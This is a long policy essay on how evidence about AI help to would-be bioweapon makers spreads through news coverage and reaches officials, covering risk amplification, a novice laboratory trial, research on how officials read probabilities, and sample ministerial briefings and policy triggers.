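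These responses have their own side effects, which can spread outward. When Switzerland recalled a contaminated soft cheese in the 1980s, French producers of the same cheese celebrated at first. But worldwide consumption then fell by more than a quarter, and people ate less of the French cheese too.

### Three Mile Island and opioids

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation it released probably killed nobody. But officials warned that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, based on a calculation that turned out to be wrong. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 144,000 people left.

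Kasperson and colleagues write that the accident's side effects included stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. Operators around the world also shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest phases of running a reactor. But amplification does not explain all of the industry's decline, because American utilities had started cancelling reactor orders before the accident as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed.

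By contrast, the public response to opioid painkillers was muted before 2011, even as the warning signs grew, according to a study described in *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022). Deaths involving prescription opioids in the United States rose from about 4,000 in 1999 to more than 16,000 in 2010.

In 1980 a medical journal published a short letter reporting only four cases of addiction among nearly 12,000 hospital patients who had received opioids. In 2017 Pamela Leung's team examined 608 later articles that cited the letter and found that 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81% did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. Without that detail, a narrow finding could reassure doctors who were prescribing opioids for months of use at home. Drug companies also had a financial interest in spreading the reassurance.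 The framework puts little emphasis on such economic incentives, according to the study in the 2022 review.

### What the research supports

*Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification substantially shaped their social and economic effects. A 2003 book edited by Nick Pidgeon, Roger Kasperson and Paul Slovic reviewed the first 15 years of research on it and includes case studies in which heavy news coverage did not by itself lead to large side effects. Trust in the people managing the risk also seemed to matter.

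The effects of amplification can also fade unevenly. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* cites a study of news stories about the risks of genetically modified food. People saw more risk and less benefit in the food when coverage increased. Their sense of risk seemed to fall as coverage did, but they still saw less benefit at least a year later.

Experiments give the clearest evidence that messages change as people pass them on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information, then had each person write a message for the next in a chain. The messages became more negative with each step, especially on topics that people dread. Showing the original information again to people later in the chain did not correct the bias, although people who knew more about the subject were less affected.

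A finding can also go unnoticed because other news displaces it. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) analysed 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and found that COVID-19 had crowded out coverage of other risks.

It is less clear to what extent news coverage causes public concern. Coverage may raise concern, but editors also choose stories they think already worry readers, so the two could rise together for either reason. According to the 2022 review, researchers have put more effort into measuring coverage than explaining how it influences people.

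### Amplified compared with what?

Critics often say that the framework predicts very little. If a risk gets a lot of attention, researchers can say that society amplified it, and if it gets little, that society attenuated it. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues reply that it is a framework, not a theory, and can still help people organise evidence and find hypotheses to test. That reasonably defends its use as a checklist, but an adviser still cannot use it to predict which finding will cause alarm.

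Another criticism, which Arie Rip and Steve Rayner both made in 1988, is that "amplified" implies a correct size that the public has departed from. *It was like the Titanic*, an essay on the blog of Scotland's James Hutton Institute, uses the example of Twitter mentions of the Zika virus. The framework has no scale for deciding how many would be too many. Calling a risk "amplified" can also be a way to dismiss people with legitimate concerns, according to the essay.

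The original paper explicitly denies that there is a "true" risk that society distorts. But it also aims to explain strong reactions to risks that experts judge to be minor, so in practice the experts' judgement becomes the standard. Later researchers, including Jerry Busby, have proposed studying how groups come to see one another's reactions as wrong, without deciding which group is right.

This criticism is particularly serious for AI uplift, because nobody knows how large the risk is. However, we can still compare each message with the one before it. For example, even if we don't know how likely an attack is, we can check whether a news story left out a trial's comparison group. This comparison shows what each person changed, but not whether the public is too worried or not worried enough.

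### How the Active Site result travelled

Hong and colleagues reported their null result together with the more favourable results for individual tasks, both in their abstract and in Active Site's announcement. One of them then wrote on METR's website about the lessons for future trials.

The Forecasting Research Institute said experts had expected the trial to show a large effect, which made the result more newsworthy. It also took one of the few measurements of how people responded to the trial. After forecasters saw the result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk spanned a notably narrower range. The trial may not account for all of the narrowing, since people's views often converge when they see what others think.

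News coverage simplified the trial's results. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* led with the trial's most favourable task, though it also reported that AI had not significantly improved completion of the whole sequence. In May the Hindustan Times reported the null result but left out that the AI group had been ahead at most of the intermediate steps. It also included interviews with two of the trial's authors. Joe Torres thought the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background, while Luca Righetti thought the fact that any novices had succeeded should not be dismissed.

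The shortest version was a single sentence in a New York Times investigation in April 2026. It reported that a study, apparently this trial, had found that chatbots can help novices learn some laboratory skills but are not particularly helpful for the full range of tasks. That is a reasonable summary, but it does not name the trial or say when it took place, how many people took part or what the comparison group did. The only other detail is that AI companies had backed the study, which might lead readers to discount it.

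### How the chatbot transcripts travelled

The investigation itself, by Gabriel Dance, was much more alarming. Scientists who test AI models had shared more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave advice on making or using biological weapons. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had tested an unnamed company's product before its release and said it had answered questions he had not thought to ask. The Malaysian newspaper The Star also published the investigation's full text, as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

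The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts, and some found parts realistic or potentially useful to skilled biologists. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to enable someone to cause harm. Most experts still consider a major catastrophe unlikely, according to the article.

These transcripts show what a model may tell an expert who knows what to ask. They do not measure uplift, because no one compared the answers with what the same person could have found online. The scientists also chose which conversations to share, so readers cannot tell how often a model gives such answers.

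The framework helps explain why the story was so easy to pass on. It had a frightened expert, a dispute between scientists and companies, and a suggestion that the companies could not control their products. There was less to retell about the Active Site trial, which did not detect a difference.

Other outlets soon produced their own versions:

- SFist, a San Francisco news site, kept the companies' replies and the point that an attack would take expertise. It dropped the research on novices and the statement that a catastrophe remains unlikely.
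- Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* kept the statement that a major attack remains unlikely.
- Mugglehead's *Yet another scare* attributed advice on making pathogens resist treatment to public models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the original, that advice came from the unnamed product that Relman had tested before release.

Mugglehead's change matters because the company had added some safeguards after Relman's test, although he thought they were insufficient. Evidence can also disappear in two steps, as when The New York Times reduced the trial to part of a sentence and SFist then left it out.

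The story then reached more specialised readers. A University of Virginia newsletter, *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)*, recommended it the next day. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, cited it in arguing for action. In August, Alexe (2026) cited it in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, an analysis for a network that studies extremism. These examples show how the message changed, but they are too few to show how many people each version reached.

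Official responses are harder to trace. A White House official told the New York Times that biodefence was part of some staff members' work, and described the administration as committed to Americans' safety. NTI lists the first serious bipartisan bill to require screening of DNA orders among the important developments of spring 2026. The bill's timing alone is not enough to conclude that either the trial or the transcripts influenced it.

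An earlier demonstration has a slightly clearer connection to policy. In 2023 the MIT scientist Kevin Esvelt used ChatGPT to help identify the materials for a dangerous pathogen, and a colleague took the unassembled pieces to a White House meeting. That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included measures on screening synthetic DNA. Many people had been asking for such screening, so the demonstration may have had little influence on those measures.

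### What each source stands to gain

AI companies can both strengthen and weaken a risk signal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that biology worried him more than any other area. When the New York Times asked about one of Claude's answers, an Anthropic safety leader stressed the difference between plausible text and what someone would need to act. Both statements could be true, and both suit the company. The first makes its models look powerful and its leaders look responsible, and the second defends its product.

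Evaluators often depend on developers for access and payment, which gives them a reason to be tactful. A confidentiality agreement prevented Relman from naming the company that had hired him. But evaluators' work also attracts more funding when people take the risk seriously. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and thinks the industry should restrict more biological information. He also co-founded SecureBio, whose virology test the New York Times cites as separate research. His warnings and that test are therefore not fully independent, though others can check the test's results.

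Campaigners benefit from alarming examples, and restrictions would make some sceptics' research harder. Brian Hie, a Stanford biologist who uses an AI model called Evo to design viruses that kill bacteria, told the New York Times that the technology had "tremendous upside". He also said that the latest version could invent new toxins, an admission that deserves extra weight because it does not help his case.

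Officials have interests too. A government that wants to lead the world in AI has a reason to understate the danger, and a biodefence agency seeking a larger budget has a reason to exaggerate it. Journalists want readers, and their publishers may have other interests. The New York Times, for example, disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright.

### Do people believe companies that warn about their own products?

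Kasperson and colleagues hypothesized in 1988 that people would find a press release from the nuclear industry less credible than a statement from an independent scientist. They were probably thinking of press releases meant to reassure. A company that warns people about its own product might be more convincing, because it seems to be speaking against its own interest.

A 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams supports this idea. People read an argument about the powers of the courts that was attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

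That advantage depends on the audience believing the speaker has something to lose. When OpenAI warned about GPT-2, some researchers saw the warning as publicity. People won't treat a warning as an admission if they think it helps sell the model.

General surveys of trust do not settle the question. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only about three in ten Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, but someone who distrusts AI companies might readily believe that their products are dangerous.

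Failed reassurance may do more lasting damage. The 2022 review describes British workshops on technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, where participants doubted assurances of safety partly because they remembered similar assurances about fracking. Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, caution against assuming that public trust in general has collapsed, so a company should not assume people will disbelieve it whatever it does. It could make a warning more credible by making an obvious sacrifice, such as delaying a release, and by letting outsiders check the evidence.

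### What researchers can do at each stage

Researchers have the most control over the first message. In 2014 Petroc Sumner's team compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research behind them and the news stories that followed. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. The team did not assign the wording of the releases, so other differences between the studies could explain part of that gap.

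A later randomised trial, led by Rachel Adams, tested more careful wording in 312 press releases. Releases with cautious claims or explicit caveats were about as likely to get news coverage as others. But when a release included a caveat, only about a fifth of the resulting stories repeated it. Researchers should therefore put the most important limits in the main claim, where they are harder to cut.

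| Stage | What can go wrong | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the study | The results cannot answer the question that officials will ask | Include a comparison group and record what experts expect |
| First announcement | A caveat sits in a separate paragraph and gets lost | Put the date, the people studied and the comparison in the main claim |
| News coverage | A reporter leaves out the comparison or names the wrong model | Offer to check the relevant sentences before publication |
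| Repetition by others | A mistake spreads from one story to the next | Correct the first story that contains it and keep an accurate summary online |
| Official response | A minister acts on a third-hand version | Brief the minister's scientific advisers directly |
| Side effects | A new rule cites the study for something it did not test | Respond to the consultation and point out the error |

People who test chatbots can do the same. They can record the model's version, how many attempts they made and how much of the answer they could find with a search engine. They can also ask other experts to judge the AI's answer alongside one compiled from the internet, without telling them which is which. None of this requires publishing the dangerous details.

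Speed matters when correcting mistakes, because when Jagiello and Hills showed people the original information again, it did not reduce the bias from what they had already heard. They also found that knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, which suggests briefing specialist journalists and scientific advisers before a study comes out.

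## Do officials respond as the public does?

Officials can misunderstand a finding even when they hear it directly from its authors. In 1951 American intelligence officers reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the report, meant a chance of about 65%, but a State Department official who read it assumed a much lower one. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

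Budescu's experiments showed that members of the public disagree in much the same way about what "very likely" means. Most research on warnings has tested students or the public, but several experiments with policymakers, politicians and security staff suggest that officials make many of the same mistakes, at least when they answer a survey with little at stake.

### Words and numbers in intelligence

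In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favourable odds.

Intelligence agencies now give their probability words official definitions, as the IPCC does, but the definitions differ. "Very likely" starts at 90% for the IPCC and at 80% in US intelligence, so a minister who reads both kinds of report has to remember two meanings. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) tested definitions based on evidence of how people interpret the words. Readers understood these better than the definitions used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's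 Defence Intelligence.

Agencies could use numbers instead, but some have resisted. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. A common worry is that numbers make guesses look rigorous and so encourage officials to take risks.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) asked 208 people at the US National War College, most of them military officers, to read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local security forces, and to rate their support for each on a seven-point scale. Some saw the odds in words, such as "likely", and others in numbers, such as 65%.

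Giving the officials numbers did not make them more willing to act. Their average support for action was 0.10 points lower with numbers, not a significant difference. In a second sample of 199 officials, numbers lowered support for action from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 1,458 members of the public recruited online, numbers lowered support for action by 0.45 points.

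The second group of officials read only one version of the hostage rescue, with middling odds. That version also produced the first group's only significant drop, of 0.92 points. The effect on officials therefore looks real for that scenario, but the others show little sign of it. In these experiments, caution meant delaying a military operation. An official who responded the same way to numbers about AI uplift might delay a safeguard, which would not necessarily be safer.

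### How sure officials are

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 probability estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The table compares their accuracy with that of online respondents who took one of the same surveys, and of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study:

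| Probability people gave | True among officials | True among online respondents | True among volunteer forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The volunteers answered different questions, so their better results are only loosely comparable. Trick questions can make anyone look overconfident, but Friedman found the same pattern in virtually every subset of more than 250 questions.

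The officials could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman scored them by the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth, so lower scores were better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and 68% of the officials did worse.

Officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time, a gap of 33 points. When they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points. An official who is asked only whether AI helps attackers might therefore be too ready to say yes. Friedman recommends that analysts always consider several hypotheses. An adviser could do this by describing what the evidence would look like if AI helped attackers and if it didn't.

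Some officials first read a short explanation, taking about two minutes, that earlier participants had been overconfident. This improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better), which is a good gain for so little time. These officials still did worse on average than if they had answered 50% to everything.

Friedman and colleagues found in their earlier study that people were more overconfident when they gave their own estimates as numbers, especially if they were poor at estimating. In the larger study, officials showed similar biases with words and numbers. Using numbers therefore seems safer when passing on an expert's estimate than when asking a minister to make one.

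### What officials do with study results

Officials briefed on uplift are asked to change their minds in response to a study. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) examined this process in 400 participants recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

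Participants estimated how much cash payments to families or free school meals would raise school enrolment, and how likely each possible effect was. They then saw invented results from two studies, with narrow, wide or no ranges, and estimated again. Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more confident in them, although they knew less about the programmes.

Participants gave more weight to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the ranges, though several tests of this were not statistically significant. In Vivalt and Coville's simulation, the typical participant would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 percentage points after six studies, while someone who weighed the evidence correctly would expect 4.1. The participant's 95% range would also be too narrow, at 2.2 points wide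 instead of 3.2.

Policymakers were not significantly more biased than the other groups or than members of the public recruited online. But with only about 80 policymakers, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

Participants did take imprecision into account when they divided a small fund between cash payments, school meals and further research. They knew that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide ranges gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments and 5.7 points more to research. Shifting money towards research would be a sensible response to the Active Site trial too.

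In a follow-up experiment, members of the public responded more to differences in precision when they saw sample sizes instead of ranges. But for the Active Site trial, the number of successes is more informative than the sample size, which sounds fairly large and could mislead officials because very few participants succeeded.

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues gave 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. The officials could trade some of their tickets to learn the result of a study of early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets that the researchers valued at about $36, and they gave up more for larger studies.

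They also changed their beliefs more after seeing a larger study, though probably by less than the difference in size justified. About a quarter did not change their beliefs at all. Hjort and colleagues found little evidence that officials favoured good news, which conflicts with Vivalt and Coville's result, but their test was imprecise. It is also unclear what would count as good news about uplift. A minister might welcome a null result as a relief, or a positive one because it supports a policy they already want.

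The Brazilian officials did not seem to care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country, but Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred studies from places like their own. The American officials had no preference between experiments and observational studies, so an adviser can't assume that an official will trust the Active Site trial more because it was randomised. The adviser may need to explain that random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group was more able to begin with.

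Hjort and colleagues also measured what mayors did later. They invited a random half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the comparison group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a mayor's municipality sent them by ten percentage points.

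So evidence can change policy when the policy is cheap and simple. Restricting an AI model is not cheap or simple, and companies would probably fight it. The mayors also heard about a solution that worked, while a briefing on uplift may describe only a possible problem.

### Elected politicians

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel decision problems, including a well-known one about an epidemic. In its usual form, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and some participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Others see the same choice described in deaths, with either 400 people certain to die or a one-in-three chance that nobody will.

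The paper's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, has results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. When the problem was put in terms of deaths, the share choosing the gamble rose from 41% to 80% among politicians and from 36% to 71% among citizens. A minister who hears how many attacks a safeguard would prevent may therefore choose differently from one who hears how many would still happen, so an adviser can give both numbers.

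In another problem, a $500 million loan programme had lost money, and participants decided whether to put in another $100 million. Among politicians, 84% said yes, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret the gap as a stronger tendency among politicians to persist with a failing investment. But participants also read that officials expected the extra money to recover the whole loss, so politicians may have trusted that forecast more. Support was no higher when the loss was $200 million than when it was $50 million, which also casts doubt on whether past losses drove the choice.

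The paper also concludes that politicians stick to existing policy more than citizens do. But in the combined results, 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens chose the plan described as the status quo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Which public findings have researchers repeated?

| Finding from students or the public | Evidence from officials |
|---|---|
| Readers disagree about what probability words mean | Kent found the same among colleagues, in an informal survey |
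| Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss changes choices | Repeated with 154 members of parliament |
| People are too sure of their own estimates | Repeated with 1,894 security officials |
| People give too little weight to a result's precision | Partly repeated, in a sample with about 80 policymakers |
| Relative figures are more persuasive than absolute ones | Repeated with health professionals, but Cochrane's 2011 review found no studies of policymakers |
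| Stating a range costs little trust | Not tested in the experiments above |
| People underestimate exponential growth | Not tested in the experiments above |
| False alarms can weaken the response to later warnings | Not tested in the experiments above |

The similar results in the first few rows give some reason to expect officials to share the public's other tendencies. But *In a League of Their Own*, a chapter comparing Dutch local politicians with students, notes that some studies find mostly differences between politicians and the public.

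### The person and the job

Officials may respond differently from the public because of personal characteristics such as expertise or confidence. Their job may also affect how they respond, since they have little time, hear from rival advisers and are blamed for mistakes. The experiments mostly test the effect of personal characteristics, because officials answered as individuals and did not have to defend a real decision.

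In the loan problem, Sheffer and colleagues tried to simulate accountability by having half the participants read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. This made no significant difference to the politicians' answers, but an imagined question from a reporter puts much less pressure on a politician than a real one.

Time pressure probably makes the survey results more relevant, because hurried officials have to rely on intuition. Friedman cites the 2003 decision to invade Iraq, when senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks. Group discussion may not correct officials' intuitions enough, since Friedman also cites research in which individual biases persisted in groups.

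Officials also have to choose between competing claims. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts said 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". Similarly, a developer could tell a minister that a model is safe while a security agency says it isn't. It would help to know whether they have different evidence or read the same evidence differently, because sharing evidence can settle only the first kind of disagreement.

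Fear of blame may affect officials and their analysts differently. A minister might fear being blamed for an attack more than for an unnecessary rule, but Grabo saw analysts soften their warnings because they feared blame for a false alarm. In a study that Friedman describes, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident, whereas the officials in Friedman's surveys were overconfident. Writing real reports could explain the analysts' underconfidence. But they were also different people answering different questions, and another study found that early US intelligence estimates on nuclear proliferation were overconfident. An agency could test whether writing official reports changes analysts' confidence by asking them for private estimates before they write a report on AI uplift, then comparing those with the estimates they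 publish.

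## How would a briefing on uplift be written and tested?

An adviser who knows all the research on numbers, trends and false alarms could still write a briefing that officials misread. People overestimate how well they understand one another, and according to *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* in Issues in Science and Technology, the error grows with the difference in their backgrounds. That difference is large between a virologist and a minister, so the adviser needs to learn what officials already believe before writing, and then test the draft on some of them.

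### Finding out what officials need to know

The mental models method covers both writing and testing a briefing. A mental model is the mixture of facts, assumptions and values that a person uses to think about a hazard. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the method about 30 years ago. *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2012) starts from the rule that a message should focus on what people need to know but don't already know.

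Researchers first ask the intended readers what decisions they face, and ask experts what they know that is relevant to those decisions. They then draw the experts' knowledge as an influence diagram, in which arrows connect each factor to the ones it affects. In a diagram for AI uplift, an arrow might run from the quality of a model's advice to a novice's success in the laboratory, and another from there to the chance of an attack. Other arrows would start from the number of people who try, their access to materials and the safeguards on the model.

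The researchers next interview people using open questions, such as "How might AI help someone make a biological weapon?", so that they answer in their own words. Comparing the answers with the diagram shows gaps in people's understanding, but only some of these matter. An official who cannot name the core tasks in the Active Site trial can still choose a sensible policy, but may act too late if they think a company can recall an open-weight model. The researchers then write a message that fills the important gaps and ask readers to say whatever comes to mind as they read it. If a draft mentions "frontier models" and a reader says, "so, the ones we have now", the writer should change the phrase to "the best models of mid-2025".

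Interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, show how much this work can change a message. People assumed that radon was a lasting contaminant, like toxic waste, but homeowners can readily fix the problem. A brochure that explained only the danger could have persuaded them that testing their homes was pointless, so it also had to explain that high radon levels can be fixed.

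Experts can lack knowledge too. In Kenya, farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses that could have reduced food poisoning. The experts had not known that shoppers feared the chemicals in the dip. Similarly, the virologists who forecast the Active Site trial greatly overestimated how well novices would do. Experts on uplift also disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, so the diagram should mark that arrow as disputed.

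The evidence for the method is favorable but limited. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on a 2014 search, found over 100 articles that applied the method, but only 12 studies that compared the resulting message with another. All 12 reported some benefit, most often in readers' knowledge. Only five assigned readers at random, and only four tested the message on its intended audience.

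### Two faulty briefings on the same evidence

The first of these invented briefings would reassure a minister too much:

| Sentence | Fault |
|---|---|
| "A rigorous trial has shown that AI does not help novices make biological weapons." | The trial did not detect an effect, which is different from showing that there is none. Participants worked with a harmless virus. |
| "Only 5.2% of people with AI finished, compared with 6.6% of those without it." | The percentages hide a difference of one person, and there is no range. |
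| "Experts expected a large effect, so they have exaggerated the danger." | Experts were wrong about novices in a laboratory. That does not show they were wrong about trained scientists or attacks. |
| "There is low confidence that newer models would do better." | Nobody has published a test of them, but "low confidence" sounds like "unlikely". |
| "No action is needed." | The sentence ignores what each possible action would cost, and it has no review date. |

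The second would alarm the minister too much:

| Sentence | Fault |
|---|---|
| "AI now outperforms every expert virologist." | One model outscored the virologists who took a written test. |
| "AI makes novices four times as accurate on dangerous biology problems." | The fourfold figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, on a computer. |
| "In the laboratory, people with AI were ahead on 21 of 22 steps." | The main result is missing. The steps are also linked, so a few capable people could put a group ahead on many of them. |
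| "AI capability is doubling every few months." | That rate comes from software tasks, and nobody has measured one for biology. |
| "A terrorist with a chatbot could start the next pandemic, so we must act now." | The sentence offers a frightening scenario without evidence of its likelihood, and does not identify an action. |

Most of the figures in both briefings are accurate, so a fact-checker would miss many of these faults. Readers' comments on a draft are more likely to reveal them.

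### A briefing with an expiry date

A sound briefing, written in December 2026, might read:

> You have to decide whether to start drafting rules on AI safeguards now or wait for better evidence. In mid-2025, researchers tested whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work like that needed to build a virus. Four of 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of 76 with only the internet. Because so few succeeded, the trial could not rule out that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The trial did not cover trained scientists, obtaining materials or the intention to attack. By April 2026, a newer model had outscored every virologist who took a written test. Newer models also avoid some mistakes that held participants back, but nobody has published a laboratory trial of them. We would advise bringing rules into force if a new trial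 shows that AI helps novices and could double their success rate, and dropping them if a trial rules out a doubling, unless AI proves to help trained scientists. Drafting takes months, so waiting for a result would delay any rules. This briefing expires on 30 June 2027 or when researchers publish the next laboratory trial, whichever comes first.

The decision comes first so that the minister knows what the evidence is for. The briefing expires after six months, which is how often the author writing for METR would like new trials. Expiry means that someone has to update the briefing or withdraw it, not that the danger has passed. An official in 2028 should therefore not find it in a file and take it as current.

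News about how much safeguards hinder legitimate research can also make a briefing out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the biology filters on Claude Fable 5 and cut wrongly blocked questions by about 85%, according to the Hindustan Times. If safeguards hinder research less, the case for requiring them is stronger even when the danger stays the same. Anthropic also said the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The briefing leaves this out because it is a developer's claim about its own product and does not show whether novices benefit.

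### Measures that do not depend on one estimate

Researchers who study policy under deep uncertainty look for measures that would do reasonably well across the whole range of estimates, instead of the best measure for one estimate. In 2001 Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave proposed that governments also decide in advance how a policy will change. Officials choose signposts (facts to monitor) and triggers (the values at which they take the next step). Under the long-term plan for London's flood defences, for example, planners monitor sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward or postpone major construction if the water rises faster or more slowly than expected.

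The next table applies the first idea to the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of a large human-caused outbreak. If such an outbreak did $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $50 million a year at the low estimate, $3 billion at the median and $10 billion at the high one. The table shows how much of that risk a measure would have to remove to pay for itself. The cost of the trials is METR's $1.9 million each, and the other costs are invented:

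| Measure | Yearly cost | Risk at 0.005% | Risk at 0.3% | Risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratory trials | $3.8 million | 7.6% | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| Screening of DNA orders | $100 million | Cannot pay for itself | 3.3% | 1% |
| Broad restrictions on AI models | $2 billion | Cannot pay for itself | 67% | 20% |

Trials look worthwhile across nearly the whole range of estimates, provided that officials would act on the results. Broad restrictions would have to prevent two-thirds of all such outbreaks, including accidents, to break even at the median estimate. Screening is a good investment at the median, but at the low estimate it is a good investment only if the outbreak would do far more than $1 trillion in damage.

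### Choosing triggers

A METR author distinguishes between when AI companies should start developing safeguards and when those safeguards have to work reliably. Governments likewise need one trigger for drafting rules and another for bringing them into force.

"Significant uplift" would be a poor trigger. A trial as large as Active Site's would miss a true doubling of the success rate about six times in ten, and officials might then stop preparing. It is safer to agree on a response to each possible result, using the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates:

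| Result of the next trial | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| The interval is entirely above 1 and reaches 2 or more | Bring the rules into force |
| The interval is entirely below 2 | Drop the rules aimed at novices |
| The interval includes both 1 and 2 | Keep preparing and pay for a larger trial |

The Active Site interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, falls in the last row. Officials might prefer a limit other than a doubling, but they should choose it before they see the result. They should also publish it, because a minister can quietly ignore an unpublished limit.

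Triggers based on regular trials come too late for open-weight models, which need a decision before release.

### American and British measures in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on ordering synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check orders for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will test the screening systems. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

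Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop an attacker who needs it, with or without AI, so the case for screening does not depend on settling the argument about uplift. Screening also has unusually broad support. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes support from both American parties but lists keeping the rules adaptable to new technology among the main challenges.

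The policy's main weakness is that it does not cover private buyers. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker could order from one. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier.

The policy's history also shows why preparation should start before the evidence is complete. The government already had a screening framework from April 2024 when an executive order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing it. The new policy came out 15 months after the order's deadline and takes full effect only in October 2027, about 29 months after the order. Rules on AI models would have no such framework to build on and would probably face more opposition.

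The text calls for a review at least every four years, which is slow compared with AI development. Missing a measurable target could trigger an earlier one. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio, a private organisation, set these goals, but a government could commit to an early review if suppliers fell well short of them in 2028.

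In the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, the British government committed £100 million to a new independent laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million, largely as credits for using their models. The laboratory will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, which would be useful even if AI never helped an attacker.

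The announcement does not mention trials of uplift. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which could pay for many trials at METR's price. The Cabinet Office does not say which findings would lead to stricter rules, so officials still have to decide how they would respond to new evidence.

### An experiment on level and trend

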